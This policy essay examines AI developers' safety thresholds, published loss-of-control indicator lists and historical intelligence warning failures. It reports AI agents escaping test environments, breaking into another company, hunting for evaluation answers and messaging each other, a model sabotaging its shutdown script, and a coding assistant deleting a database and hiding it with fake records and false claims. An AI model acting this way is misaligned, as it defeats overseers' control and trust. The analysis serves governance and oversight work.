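OpenAI's threshold for the same ability is no more precise. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI still declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it, and Zvi credits the company for not avoiding the question. The declaration added no new obligations, because the framework requires only High-level security controls at this point, and the model's hacking ability already required those. The next threshold will be a better test of OpenAI's honesty, because the company has promised to halt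 development if a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

### Thresholds and incidents compared

| Event in 2026 | Threshold | Evidence | Promised response | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first model at High for hacking, February | High, hacking | OpenAI treated the model as High | Safeguards before release | Released with safeguards, which OpenAI strengthened at later launches |
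| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August and September | Critical, hacking | Fresh tests and expert-led trials | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Paused work below a new security bar, delayed parts of the release, limited access |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, November | High, AI research | OpenAI's tests of research tasks | High-level security controls | Released with more monitoring |
| Anthropic's research speed | Sustained doubling | Anthropic found none; METR estimated about double on well-specified tasks | Stricter safeguards | None, as Anthropic judged the threshold unmet |
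| Hugging Face break-in, July | None | Agents attacked another company | None | Two-week training pause, largest run on hold until 28 August |
| Model in training reaches the internet, September | None in the framework | OpenAI's investigation | None in the framework | 11-day stop for the most capable models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | None | Internal tests of behaviour | None | Release shelved |

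The longest general stops in the table followed incidents. Incidents are hard to dispute, and in July another company had already made the incident public. Evidence about a threshold comes from inside the developer and accumulates gradually, which leaves room for a partial response. But OpenAI acted on Astra before the model had done any harm, whereas it took the escapes seriously only after its agents had broken into someone else's systems. A modest response to a threshold, made in time, can be more useful than a large response after an incident.

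OpenAI has been using the lessons of the incidents to write rules that apply in advance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company admits that it can't yet do this as rigorously as the aviation or nuclear industries. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders now want every developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit, but they leave open who would enforce this. They would also base the limits largely on perplexity, which outsiders can't verify.

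### What this does to the government's second assumption

The hypothetical government assumes that developers keep to their thresholds even when doing so is against their interests, and its planners estimated a 20 per cent chance that this assumption was failing. Their trigger was a developer loosening a threshold and then, within 60 days, releasing a model that had reached the old one. If the trigger had been in force in 2026, Anthropic's rewrite would probably not have set it off, because Anthropic changed what it promised to do, and the trigger required a loosened threshold.

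If the planners decide that a developer is three times as likely to drop a pledge to pause if the assumption is failing as if it is holding, the odds of failure rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4. That is a 43 per cent chance, just above the 40 per cent at which the government should require approval before each release. The planners should also count Astra's delay as reassuring evidence. They judged the original indicator, a major release postponed to meet a threshold, to be a quarter as likely if the assumption was failing. Astra's delay was shorter and partly due to the Hugging Face incident, so they might call it half as likely. The odds then fall to 3 to 8, a 27 per cent chance. The government should still pass its law with the strictest duties suspended, but should not yet bring those duties into force.

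These ratios are guesses, and a slightly harsher view of either event would bring the estimate close to 40 per cent again. The planners would do better to split the assumption into two parts, that developers announce when they reach a threshold and that what they do next is enough. OpenAI did announce that Astra had reached a threshold, even though this was to its disadvantage. There is very little independent evidence on the second part, since OpenAI specified the controls after it suspected that Astra had reached the threshold, and then judged its own controls to be working.

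ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside evaluators, including METR, will get access to OpenAI's internal models, data and staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The evaluators will focus on training and internal use, where the July escape happened, but they aren't responsible for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

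Laws could cover some of the companies' safety practices. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit the rules in California and the EU, and noted that some of them go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could drop those extra practices as easily as Anthropic dropped its pledge.

The government could therefore require each developer to publish the safeguards for a threshold before any of its models reaches it, so that evaluators can compare the developer's response with what it published. It could also require a report whenever an AI agent reaches the internet from a closed test. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, about six weeks before its agents got into Hugging Face.

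## Indicator lists published for AI and how they have held up

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, published a list of signs that people might be losing control of an AI system. One was a system getting into networks it had no permission to use, and the list suggested watching for unexpected network connections. Three months later, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet from their closed test environments. OpenAI itself had not written down any event that would show these environments were failing. A published sign helps only if somebody is looking for it and knows how to respond.

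The trigger in the hypothetical government's strategy has five parts: an assumption, an observable sign, a threshold, somebody responsible and a response. These are a useful test of the several lists of AI indicators that institutes and forecasters have published, although most of the writers were attempting something more modest than a trigger.

### Levels of losing control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based IST's list mainly on four closed-door discussions between April and October 2025, with people from AI companies, safety research organisations, universities and policy groups. They also interviewed researchers and engineers and ran two crisis simulations. The simulations convinced them that policymakers had little idea what a loss of control would involve. Their list has seven indicators:

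- *Scheming*: secretly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend while appearing to behave well.
- *Manipulation*: exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to gain access or escape security controls.
- *Deception*: systematically creating false beliefs, by lying or by leaving things out.
- *Self-preservation*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what the operators allowed.
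- *Goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but not elsewhere. One system learned to collect coins that were always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coins, it ignored them and ran to the right.
- *Model and behaviour drift*: gradually losing good behaviour after release.

Some of these are much easier to observe than others. Unauthorised resource acquisition leaves traces in network logs. The suggested sign of scheming is written reasoning that is missing or inconsistent, but the same paper cites research in which models did not disclose their real reasoning. Reasoning that looks complete is therefore only weak evidence that a model is not scheming.

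Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere, but their evidence varies in quality. In 79 of 100 runs of one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script that would have shut it down. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage in follow-up tests, so some of it may have been a misunderstanding, but they did not eliminate it for every model. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12 per cent of AI-written files. People write insecure code too, so the figure is weak evidence about control without a human rate for comparison, and an indicator that ordinary bugs can satisfy has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

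The framework then sorts the evidence into a baseline and five warning levels:

- *Level 0*: no indications anywhere.
- *Level 1*: indications only in research or controlled evaluations.
- *Level 2*: isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
- *Level 3*: several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs that are becoming more frequent or sophisticated.
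- *Level 4*: widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that operate outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms.
- *Level 5*: broken control mechanisms, corrections that don't work, and harm on a large scale.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues join many of these conditions with semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear whether a level requires all of them or just one. This makes their first example hard to classify. In 2025 an AI coding assistant that had been told to change nothing deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The researchers call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But they also find three indicators in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), along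 with concealment and obvious harm, which suggests Level 4.

They decline to name the current level, calling it beyond the scope of their research. The database incident still rules out Levels 0 and 1, because it happened in real use. If one case with three indicators is enough for Level 4, the world had reached that level before they published the scale, leaving only one higher level to warn about.

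### Which level was Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the incident could be placed at almost any level. Level 1 is possible because the agents were taking part in an evaluation, although it was hardly controlled after they got out. Level 2 covers an isolated incident in real use. Hugging Face's systems were in real use, but the research model that did most of the work never was, and agents had been escaping since May.

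Level 3 requires only two indicators in the same system. The agents clearly acquired resources without authorisation. They were also looking for the answers to their evaluation instead of solving it. This matches one of the signs IST lists for goal misgeneralisation, which is meeting an objective by harmful or unintended means.

Level 4 requires a third indicator, which could be manipulation. IST's definition of manipulation includes coordinating with other AI systems to escape security controls, and the agents had been leaving one another messages. An official who counts those messages as manipulation would assign Level 4, while one who thinks manipulation requires a human victim may assign Level 3. There is a weak case for Level 5 because containment failed again after OpenAI's fixes, but the harm was far below the scale that Level 5 describes.

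Most of the ambiguity would go away if a single condition were enough for a level and "real use" included any system belonging to somebody other than the developer. The break-in would then be Level 4, but so would the deleted database, and the level would have stood at 4 since 2025, leaving the scale little room to warn of anything worse. To be useful, the conditions need numbers, such as how many incidents at what cost within what period, and the scale needs a rule for moving back down.

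The levels also have no responses attached. IST modelled them on systems such as DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness, and Britain's terrorism threat levels, which security staff use to adjust their precautions. IST's scale would let companies and officials agree on responses in advance, and IST promised to publish ways of reducing the risk later. The responses are urgent because, according to the paper, by Level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale and may act faster than people can intervene. Preparation for any response that takes months to get ready therefore has to start at Level 2 or 3.

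Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not name an assumption either, but their framework relies on one. They expect that a loss of control would most likely emerge gradually, and a scale with steps is useful only if events pass through those steps.

The same paper describes a list that US senators wrote into a bill in September 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make loss of control one of the incidents that the Department of Energy might have to evaluate. Unlike IST's framework, the bill names a responsible body. But its definition of loss of control, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, includes a system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Taken literally, that definition covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. The department would need a much narrower one before it could base decisions on the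 list.

### RAND's table of disputed questions

Sarma and colleagues did more to connect their indicators to assumptions. Their table, which RAND published in April 2026, covers five domains of AI progress. For each, they give the current status, an indicator to monitor and the disputed question that a change would help to answer. The last column below adds what happened later in the year.

| Domain | Disputed question | Status in early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
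|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning? | Well below experts on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Best models close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath's hardest tier |
| Automation of AI research | Could AI greatly speed up AI development? | AI helps with programming, but people direct the research | Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research, and METR estimates that progress there has roughly doubled in speed |
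| Economic usefulness | How quickly do new abilities change the economy? | Some workers more productive, no visible effect on national statistics | AI companies' revenue ahead of forecasts, which is not a measure of productivity |
| Investment in computing | Do ever larger training runs keep paying off? | Largest runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Hard for outsiders to establish |
| Sensitive capabilities | Can models carry out dangerous operations or only describe them? | Broad knowledge, limited ability to act alone | OpenAI rates Astra Critical for hacking |

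The first status entry was doubtful from the start. Elsewhere in the report, Sarma and colleagues give ARC-AGI-2 scores of roughly 85 per cent for a Google model and 70 per cent for an Anthropic one, as of 20 February. Those scores are hard to reconcile with "well below expert level". Language models wrote most of the report's first draft and people checked the facts, which may or may not explain the mismatch.

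The last entry went out of date within five months, at least for hacking, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical. It may still be right about biology, because a model can plan an experiment without being able to carry it out. Sarma and colleagues put hacking, biology and autonomous operations in one row, so a single status covers all three. Separate rows would have made the change in hacking easier to notice.

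A reader who noticed these changes would still have had to work out how to respond, because the table has no thresholds. It was meant to help people follow events without committing to a response. Another chapter does connect the disputed questions to strategies. People who think current methods are sufficient expect AGI by the early 2030s and have reason to invest urgently in safety. People who think those methods will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later, and would concentrate on governing narrower AI systems and try not to overspend on preparation.

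Suppose that in April a minister gave the first group a 25 per cent chance of being right. Suppose she also thought models had a 60 per cent chance of nearly saturating both benchmarks by the end of the year if current methods were sufficient, and 20 per cent if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the near-saturation should raise her estimate from 25 to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and she could reasonably choose a lower ratio because companies may have trained for that style of problem. Almost any plausible ratio would still have moved her towards urgent investment.

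The row on AI research needs more caution. Sarma and colleagues point out that automating more of the work doesn't necessarily speed up progress, because companies may need the automation just to keep their current pace. Anthropic's 26 per cent measures how much of the work Claude does. METR's estimate is better evidence on the disputed question because it measures how fast the models are improving.

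RAND suggested reassessing strategy once more than half of AI research was automated, but Anthropic's August figure was still well below that. A government that waited for this threshold would have had no reason to reopen its strategy when METR reported that progress had roughly doubled in speed. The indicator was relevant, but the government would also have needed a threshold for the speed of progress.

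No specific person or organization is responsible for the table. Sarma and colleagues leave the assessment of sensitive capabilities to "appropriate agencies". They also think annual assessments will be too slow if the most dramatic changes come in the late 2020s. A table of this kind therefore needs an owner who updates it several times a year and dates every entry.

### Marking a scenario like an exam

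Forecasters have also used detailed scenarios as indicator lists, checking them later against events. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems at a fictional company, OpenBrain, take over the company's programming, then its research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the AI 2027 team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. He accepts that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. The story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

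*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) assesses the first year of the AI 2027 forecast. The method is to describe a concrete future, wait, estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario, and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

A pace of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For example, the leading company in the scenario is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much by October, six months after publication, which gives a pace of about a third on a simple calculation.

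Overall, the graders put the pace at roughly 65 per cent. The separate results differed a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, they had predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, up from 72. The best model reached 74.5.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion they had predicted.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, but they had very little information about the largest training runs. They guessed that nobody had substantially exceeded the run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. RAND's entry on investment in computing is hard to update for the same reason.
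- AI was speeding up AI research less than they had expected.

Much of the score depends on how the graders combine the results. They average the results within each category, such as computing power, and then combine the categories. If they had weighted all 15 predictions equally, the mean pace would have been 75 per cent and the median 84, because seven of the 15 concern computing power. They think that would give computing power too much weight, which is reasonable, but the choice changes the implied dates. In the scenario, AI begins to improve rapidly in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, that would take 32 months and begin around December 2027. At 84 per cent, it would begin around May 2027.

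They found that METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from their forecasting model, and 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory they had originally published, which contained an error.

In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that the 17 per cent score for research was so low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The AI Futures Project now thinks AI was helping about as much in late 2025 as it had originally assumed for early 2025. A government tracking this assumption as a signpost would have seen the reading fall even though AI was helping more than before.

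Other people who checked the scenario got different results. In *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside commentator judged in autumn 2025 that progress was roughly one month behind the scenario after about six months, or about 83 per cent of the predicted pace. The predictions checked were those for mid-2025, many of them about AI agents, and they had held up better than the scenario's numerical predictions.

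Forecasters who made ordinary predictions for 2025 made similar mistakes. One who registered predictions in December 2024 reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they were somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. The AI Futures Project cites a survey with the same pattern, in which forecasters expected about half the combined revenue that the leading companies earned. An average pace hides this difference, which matters because a planner worried about jobs would care more about revenue, while one worried about hacking would care more about benchmark scores.

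Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. But someone can predict rapid benchmark progress and still expect human-level AI late because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of it, and no benchmark score would settle that disagreement.

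A reader made a related objection in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, quoting a retrospective on an older forecast of when AI would transform the economy. That forecast was nearly right about spending and the cost of computing, but it failed because it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the real figure was about 200 per cent. A high average mark for its other estimates would have been misleading.

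The graders didn't score the descriptive parts of the scenario, although one of them matters a lot for governance. In the story, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, but in early 2026 the graders estimated that the best American company led by no more than two months. A closer race puts more pressure on developers to loosen their thresholds, so this error bears directly on the government's second assumption. The government can learn very little about whether companies will keep their promises from a wrong forecast of a programming benchmark score.

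Some descriptive predictions were hard to grade. The team had predicted that 2025 would bring no unprompted chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Then xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had encouraged it, so the graders could only call this a potential counterexample. Another reader pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

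The scenario also predicts that AI will be making AI software research 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about the same, which suggests that the scenario is now on track on the measure where it had done badly. The two figures aren't quite comparable, though, because AI was already giving some help during METR's baseline period.

Another prediction, from the forecasting model behind the scenario, is an 80 per cent time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours in May. Doubling every four months would bring that to about 15 hours at the end of December, and even doubling every 89 days would bring it to only about 25. The prediction will almost certainly fail unless progress has sped up enormously since May.

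The marks are still useful because the team wrote down numbers and dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticises Anthropic for predicting powerful AI by early 2027 without making intermediate predictions. The post gives the forecast about a 6 per cent chance and tries to work out what would have to happen along the way for it to come true. Without intermediate predictions, people can check such a forecast only when its deadline arrives.

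But the graders guessed in early 2026 that, even at the end of the year, it would be difficult to be highly confident about whether the rapid improvement would begin in 2027. A government that needs a year or two to pass a law would have to start before the checklist gives a clear answer.

### Watching AI research from inside and outside

A workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025 tackled the indicator that matters most to the government's third assumption. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four ways that the automation of AI research could go:

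- AI does more and more of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next, until progress explodes.
- The same thing starts to happen, but each improvement yields too little to keep it going, and progress levels off.
- AI automates some tasks, such as programming, but the tasks it can't do limit the overall speed.
- People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do, so they remain essential even if progress is fast.

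Toner and colleagues found that new evidence may not settle whether AI progress will be fast or slow, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. For example, someone who expects slow progress might point out that models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects fast progress could reply that the software around the model is at fault, and that performance will jump when engineers fix it. In Bayesian terms, the two sides would assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence.

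They still recommend collecting indicators and group them by source. The first group covers abilities that heavy automation would probably require, such as completing long tasks, handling "messy" tasks that have no clear instructions or marking scheme, and learning new facts while working.

The second group is a ladder of research skills that rises from engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and expected little evidence about them until shortly before full automation. Their partial solution is to measure how long models take to move from each rung to the next.

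The third group is information from inside companies, such as how they divide their research spending, whether they stop hiring junior engineers, and how long they use a model privately before releasing it. These signs come from real work, but companies can keep them secret, and some would appear late. If AI took over research quickly, companies might sideline their staff before changing whom they hired.

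One sign in the third group, whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, separates the four possibilities particularly well. If they do, the fourth is more likely, and if they run out of such work, the first or second is. Benchmark scores and the share of code that AI writes wouldn't show this, so it would be worth asking companies directly.

Some of the evidence they asked for now exists. They suggested recording the share of improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author, and Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads is fairly close to that. METR has tested whether models can design a useful evaluation, a messy task that resembles the upper rungs of the ladder.

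The workshop's pessimism about new data has also held up so far, since METR and the economists Naam cites still disagree about what caused the recent acceleration.

Another workshop went further towards triggers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports on a two-day meeting of 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government. They generally agreed on two thresholds for AI research done autonomously by AI systems, with measurable indicators, and on four recommendations for developers. Developers are meant to follow the recommendations before they reach the thresholds, which gives them some warning time. The agreement doesn't bind any company, though, and the companies would again be judging themselves.

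### From a list to a decision

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention some decisions that followed the kind of evidence on their list. OpenAI developed training methods to reduce scheming after its 2025 tests with the evaluation group Apollo Research found that models behaved better when they recognised an evaluation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. Both decisions came before IST published its list, and OpenAI was responding to an experiment on its own models.

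The AI Futures Project intends the marking of its scenario to change its forecast, but the effect is hard to separate from that of everything else it learned. It had already lengthened its timelines during 2025, before it published the marks, and it treats the marking as an addition to its other forecasting methods.

The hypothetical government could combine the useful parts of several lists. For its assumption about AI research, it could take RAND's figure of 50 per cent and add a date, as the forecasters do. The evaluation office might then review the strategy within 30 days if outside evaluators find, by June 2027, that AI leads more than half of the research at two developers. The government would keep its existing signpost for research speed, so that its response doesn't depend only on how a company defines "leads".

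The table compares the lists as published.

| List | Assumption | Observable sign | Threshold | Who is responsible | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control levels, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | None named, but relies on gradual change | Clear for some of the seven indicators | Six levels with ambiguous wording | Nobody | Left to later papers |
| US Senate bill on AI risk | None | Very broad | None | Department of Energy | Evaluation |
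| Capability table, Sarma and colleagues | Yes, as disputed questions | Yes, for each domain | None in the table, two examples elsewhere | "Appropriate agencies", for one domain | Revise assumptions |
| *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project | The scenario itself | Yes, many with numbers | Yes, with dates | The forecasters | Adjust the forecast |
| Research automation indicators, Toner and colleagues | Four competing possibilities | Yes, many of them inside companies | None for the indicators | Mostly companies, which hold the data | Options for greater transparency |
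| *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* | Ways that automated research could become dangerous | Yes, measurable | Two | Frontier developers | Four recommendations |

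## Why warnings are missed or ignored

People can still be surprised when their indicator list has an owner, a threshold and a response attached. Somebody has to notice the sign, believe it and persuade a person with the power to act. Intelligence services have a much longer record of missing or ignoring warnings than AI companies do, and inquiries into the worst surprises made much of the evidence public.

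### Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of how the Americans failed to foresee the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941. She separated *signals*, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from *noise*, the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. The Americans had plenty of signals, because their codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages that year. In September, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. In hindsight the request looks like preparation for a bombing raid, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and most officers who read the message took it for ordinary, if thorough, spying.

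Some of the noise was accurate information about Japanese attacks in South-East Asia, which came within hours of the one on Hawaii. On 27 November the US Navy sent its commanders a "war warning" that listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as targets. The Army told its commander in Hawaii, General Walter Short, to expect hostilities. He prepared for sabotage by parking his aircraft close together, where guards could watch them, and reported this to Washington. Nobody there told him he had misunderstood, and the aircraft were easy targets.

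The Navy also misread radio silence. In the first days of December, its intelligence officers in Hawaii couldn't find several Japanese aircraft carriers in the radio traffic. They had lost track of carriers before when the ships were in home waters, and they assumed the carriers were there again. But carriers crossing the Pacific under orders not to use their radios would have been just as quiet. The silence was about equally likely in either case, a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should have given the officers little reassurance.

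The method failed in the choice of indicators and the responses attached to them. Nobody had worked out what Japan would have to do before attacking Hawaii, so officers judged each message as it came in against what they already expected. The response was also vague, and Washington and General Short understood different things by an alert. The historian David Kahn disagreed with Wohlstetter about the signals, pointing out that no intercepted message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. He concluded that the Americans had too little information, however well they sorted it. They seem to have had good evidence that war was close but very poor evidence of where it would start.

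### The Yom Kippur War

Before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence had an explicit assumption about when the enemy would attack, which the Americans had lacked in 1941. Officers called it the Concept. They assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Much of the evidence came from an excellent source close to the Egyptian leadership, and the Concept was probably correct for some time.

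In October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals that they would fight with the weapons they had. They planned to cross the Suez Canal and stay under the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles, so they didn't need to be able to bomb Israeli airfields. A year later there were clear signs of an attack. Egypt massed its army along the canal and called this an exercise. King Hussein of Jordan privately warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, about Syria. Soviet advisers' families hurriedly left Egypt and Syria. A lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command wrote two papers arguing that the exercise was a cover for war, and his superior didn't pass them on. On 5 October Israeli military intelligence described the threatening Egyptian deployment in detail and still rated the chance of an attack as low. Egypt and Syria attacked the next day.

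A false alarm had made the Concept harder to challenge. In the spring of 1973, Israel took expensive precautions against the advice of its intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, and no attack came. Zeira had been right, so people trusted him in October. *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (Uri Bar-Joseph, 2005) also argues that Zeira delayed switching on special listening devices in Egypt while other leaders believed they were running. If so, those leaders were reassured by the lack of warnings from devices that were off. Zeira rejected much of the blame in his memoir.

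In the terms of assumption-based planning, the Israelis did the first step well but erred in the second, where planners ask what could break an assumption. They thought of one way theirs could fail, the arrival of new weapons, and watched for that, but they missed the possibility that Sadat would settle for a smaller war.

Ministers who heard only that the probability of war was "low" also couldn't judge whether it was high enough to justify calling up the reserves. Suppose an analyst put the chance of war at 2 per cent in September, and the signs of early October were ten times more likely if war was coming than if it wasn't. The chance would then be 17 per cent, which many people would call low. But if calling up the reserves cost 1 and averted a loss of 20, the cost-loss rule would have justified it at any probability above 5 per cent.

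### Operation RYAN

The KGB had the opposite trouble with its indicator list in the 1980s. Its head, Yuri Andropov, feared that the United States was planning a surprise nuclear attack, and in 1981 he ordered his officers abroad to look for preparations. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later published some of the orders with the historian Christopher Andrew in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991).

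KGB officers in London had to count the lit windows and parked cars at the Ministry of Defence outside working hours. They also had to watch for blood drives and changes in the price paid to donors, although British donors were not paid. Moscow thought the government might also warn church leaders and bankers. By late 1984 the KGB's list had grown to 292 indicators.

With a list that long, some indicators are almost certain to appear for innocent reasons. If each of 292 indicators had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given month, and they were independent, officers would see about three in a typical month and at least one in 95 months out of 100. According to Gordievsky, he and his colleagues in London didn't believe that an attack was coming, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

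In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some historians think Soviet leaders came close to mistaking it for a real attack, while others find little sign of panic in the Soviet records. Either way, RYAN failed at the third step, defining signposts. Many of its indicators were about as likely in peacetime as before an attack, nobody seems to have treated the absence of a sign as evidence that no attack was coming, and the people reporting had a reason to find warning signs.

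Patton's officers also collected odd details, but they used them to check a suspicion they already had, and a committee argued every week about what the evidence meant. This matters for the separate team that the hypothetical government sets up to look for dangerous capabilities the evaluators missed. A strong incentive to find some is useful, but KGB officers had roughly the same incentive, so someone outside the team should have to reproduce a finding before it counts.

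### Warning as persuasion

Cynthia Grabo spent much of her career writing for the Watch Committee, the panel of senior officers that Patton described. In the early 1970s she wrote a classified handbook, published in 2002 as *Anticipating Surprise*. She thought people failed to understand that a warning is a judgement about what an enemy probably intends. Facts do not amount to a warning, however many there are, until an analyst draws a conclusion from them. A majority vote does not produce a warning either, since the analyst who has studied the evidence most closely may be the only one to reach the conclusion.

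Grabo holds that a warning must also reach somebody who can act on it, and that this person must realise he has been warned. Much of what agencies count as warning, such as a worrying sentence on page six of a daily report, doesn't meet this standard. OpenAI's security alert of 27 June 2026 wouldn't meet it either, because the staff who looked into it saw no need to stop the run.

Richard Betts argued in a 1978 *World Politics* article, subtitled *Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*, that the worst mistakes are most often made by the leaders who receive information, and seldom by the people who collect it. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is nearly always ambiguous, and busy leaders fill the gaps with their existing beliefs, which they often have good reasons to hold.

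Betts then went through the usual remedies and found a drawback in each. Agencies could assume the worst whenever the evidence is unclear, but that is expensive, and after several false alarms people stop listening. They could let several teams compete, but a leader with conflicting reports can pick the one he likes. They could appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against the prevailing view, but once the role becomes routine, colleagues learn to discount it. Israel set up such a unit after 1973. Studies that Artner and colleagues reviewed support Betts's doubts, suggesting that a devil's advocate doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes leaves them more confident. Betts thought reforms could help a little, but he advised leaders to choose policies that would survive a failure of warning.

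Even if some failures are inevitable, as Betts argues, he drew mainly on disasters, which can't show how often warnings work. Ariel Levite, in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American commanders had warning and used it. Their codebreakers knew that the Japanese were about to attack a place the Japanese called AF. To test whether this was Midway, they had the island send an uncoded message saying that it was short of fresh water. A Japanese signal soon reported that AF was short of water. Such a report was nearly certain if AF was Midway and nearly impossible otherwise.

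In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl studied foiled terrorist plots as well as successful attacks. He found that warnings tended to work when they were specific about the threat and leaders were ready to listen. General warnings, even correct ones, rarely led to action. This is encouraging for a narrow trigger, such as a named developer releasing a model that had reached a published threshold. But a government that hopes to act on the broader worry that AI research is moving too fast may never get a warning as clear as the message about water. For dangers of that kind, Betts's advice to hedge still seems right.

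### What has been tested

After the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons in 2002, American law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques such as indicator lists and checks of key assumptions. Artner and colleagues tried a small review of how well they work, and read 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014:

| Papers | Number read | Used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments | 29 | 6 |
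| National Intelligence Council papers | 14 | 4, two of them only in a box or appendix |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues | 20 | 8 |

Papers that used a technique considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to forecast only that current trends would continue. But most papers in the third group that described alternative scenarios didn't list signs that would show which one was coming true. Artner and colleagues judged the papers' reasoning but didn't check whether the forecasts were right, and they acknowledge that they read too few papers to generalise.

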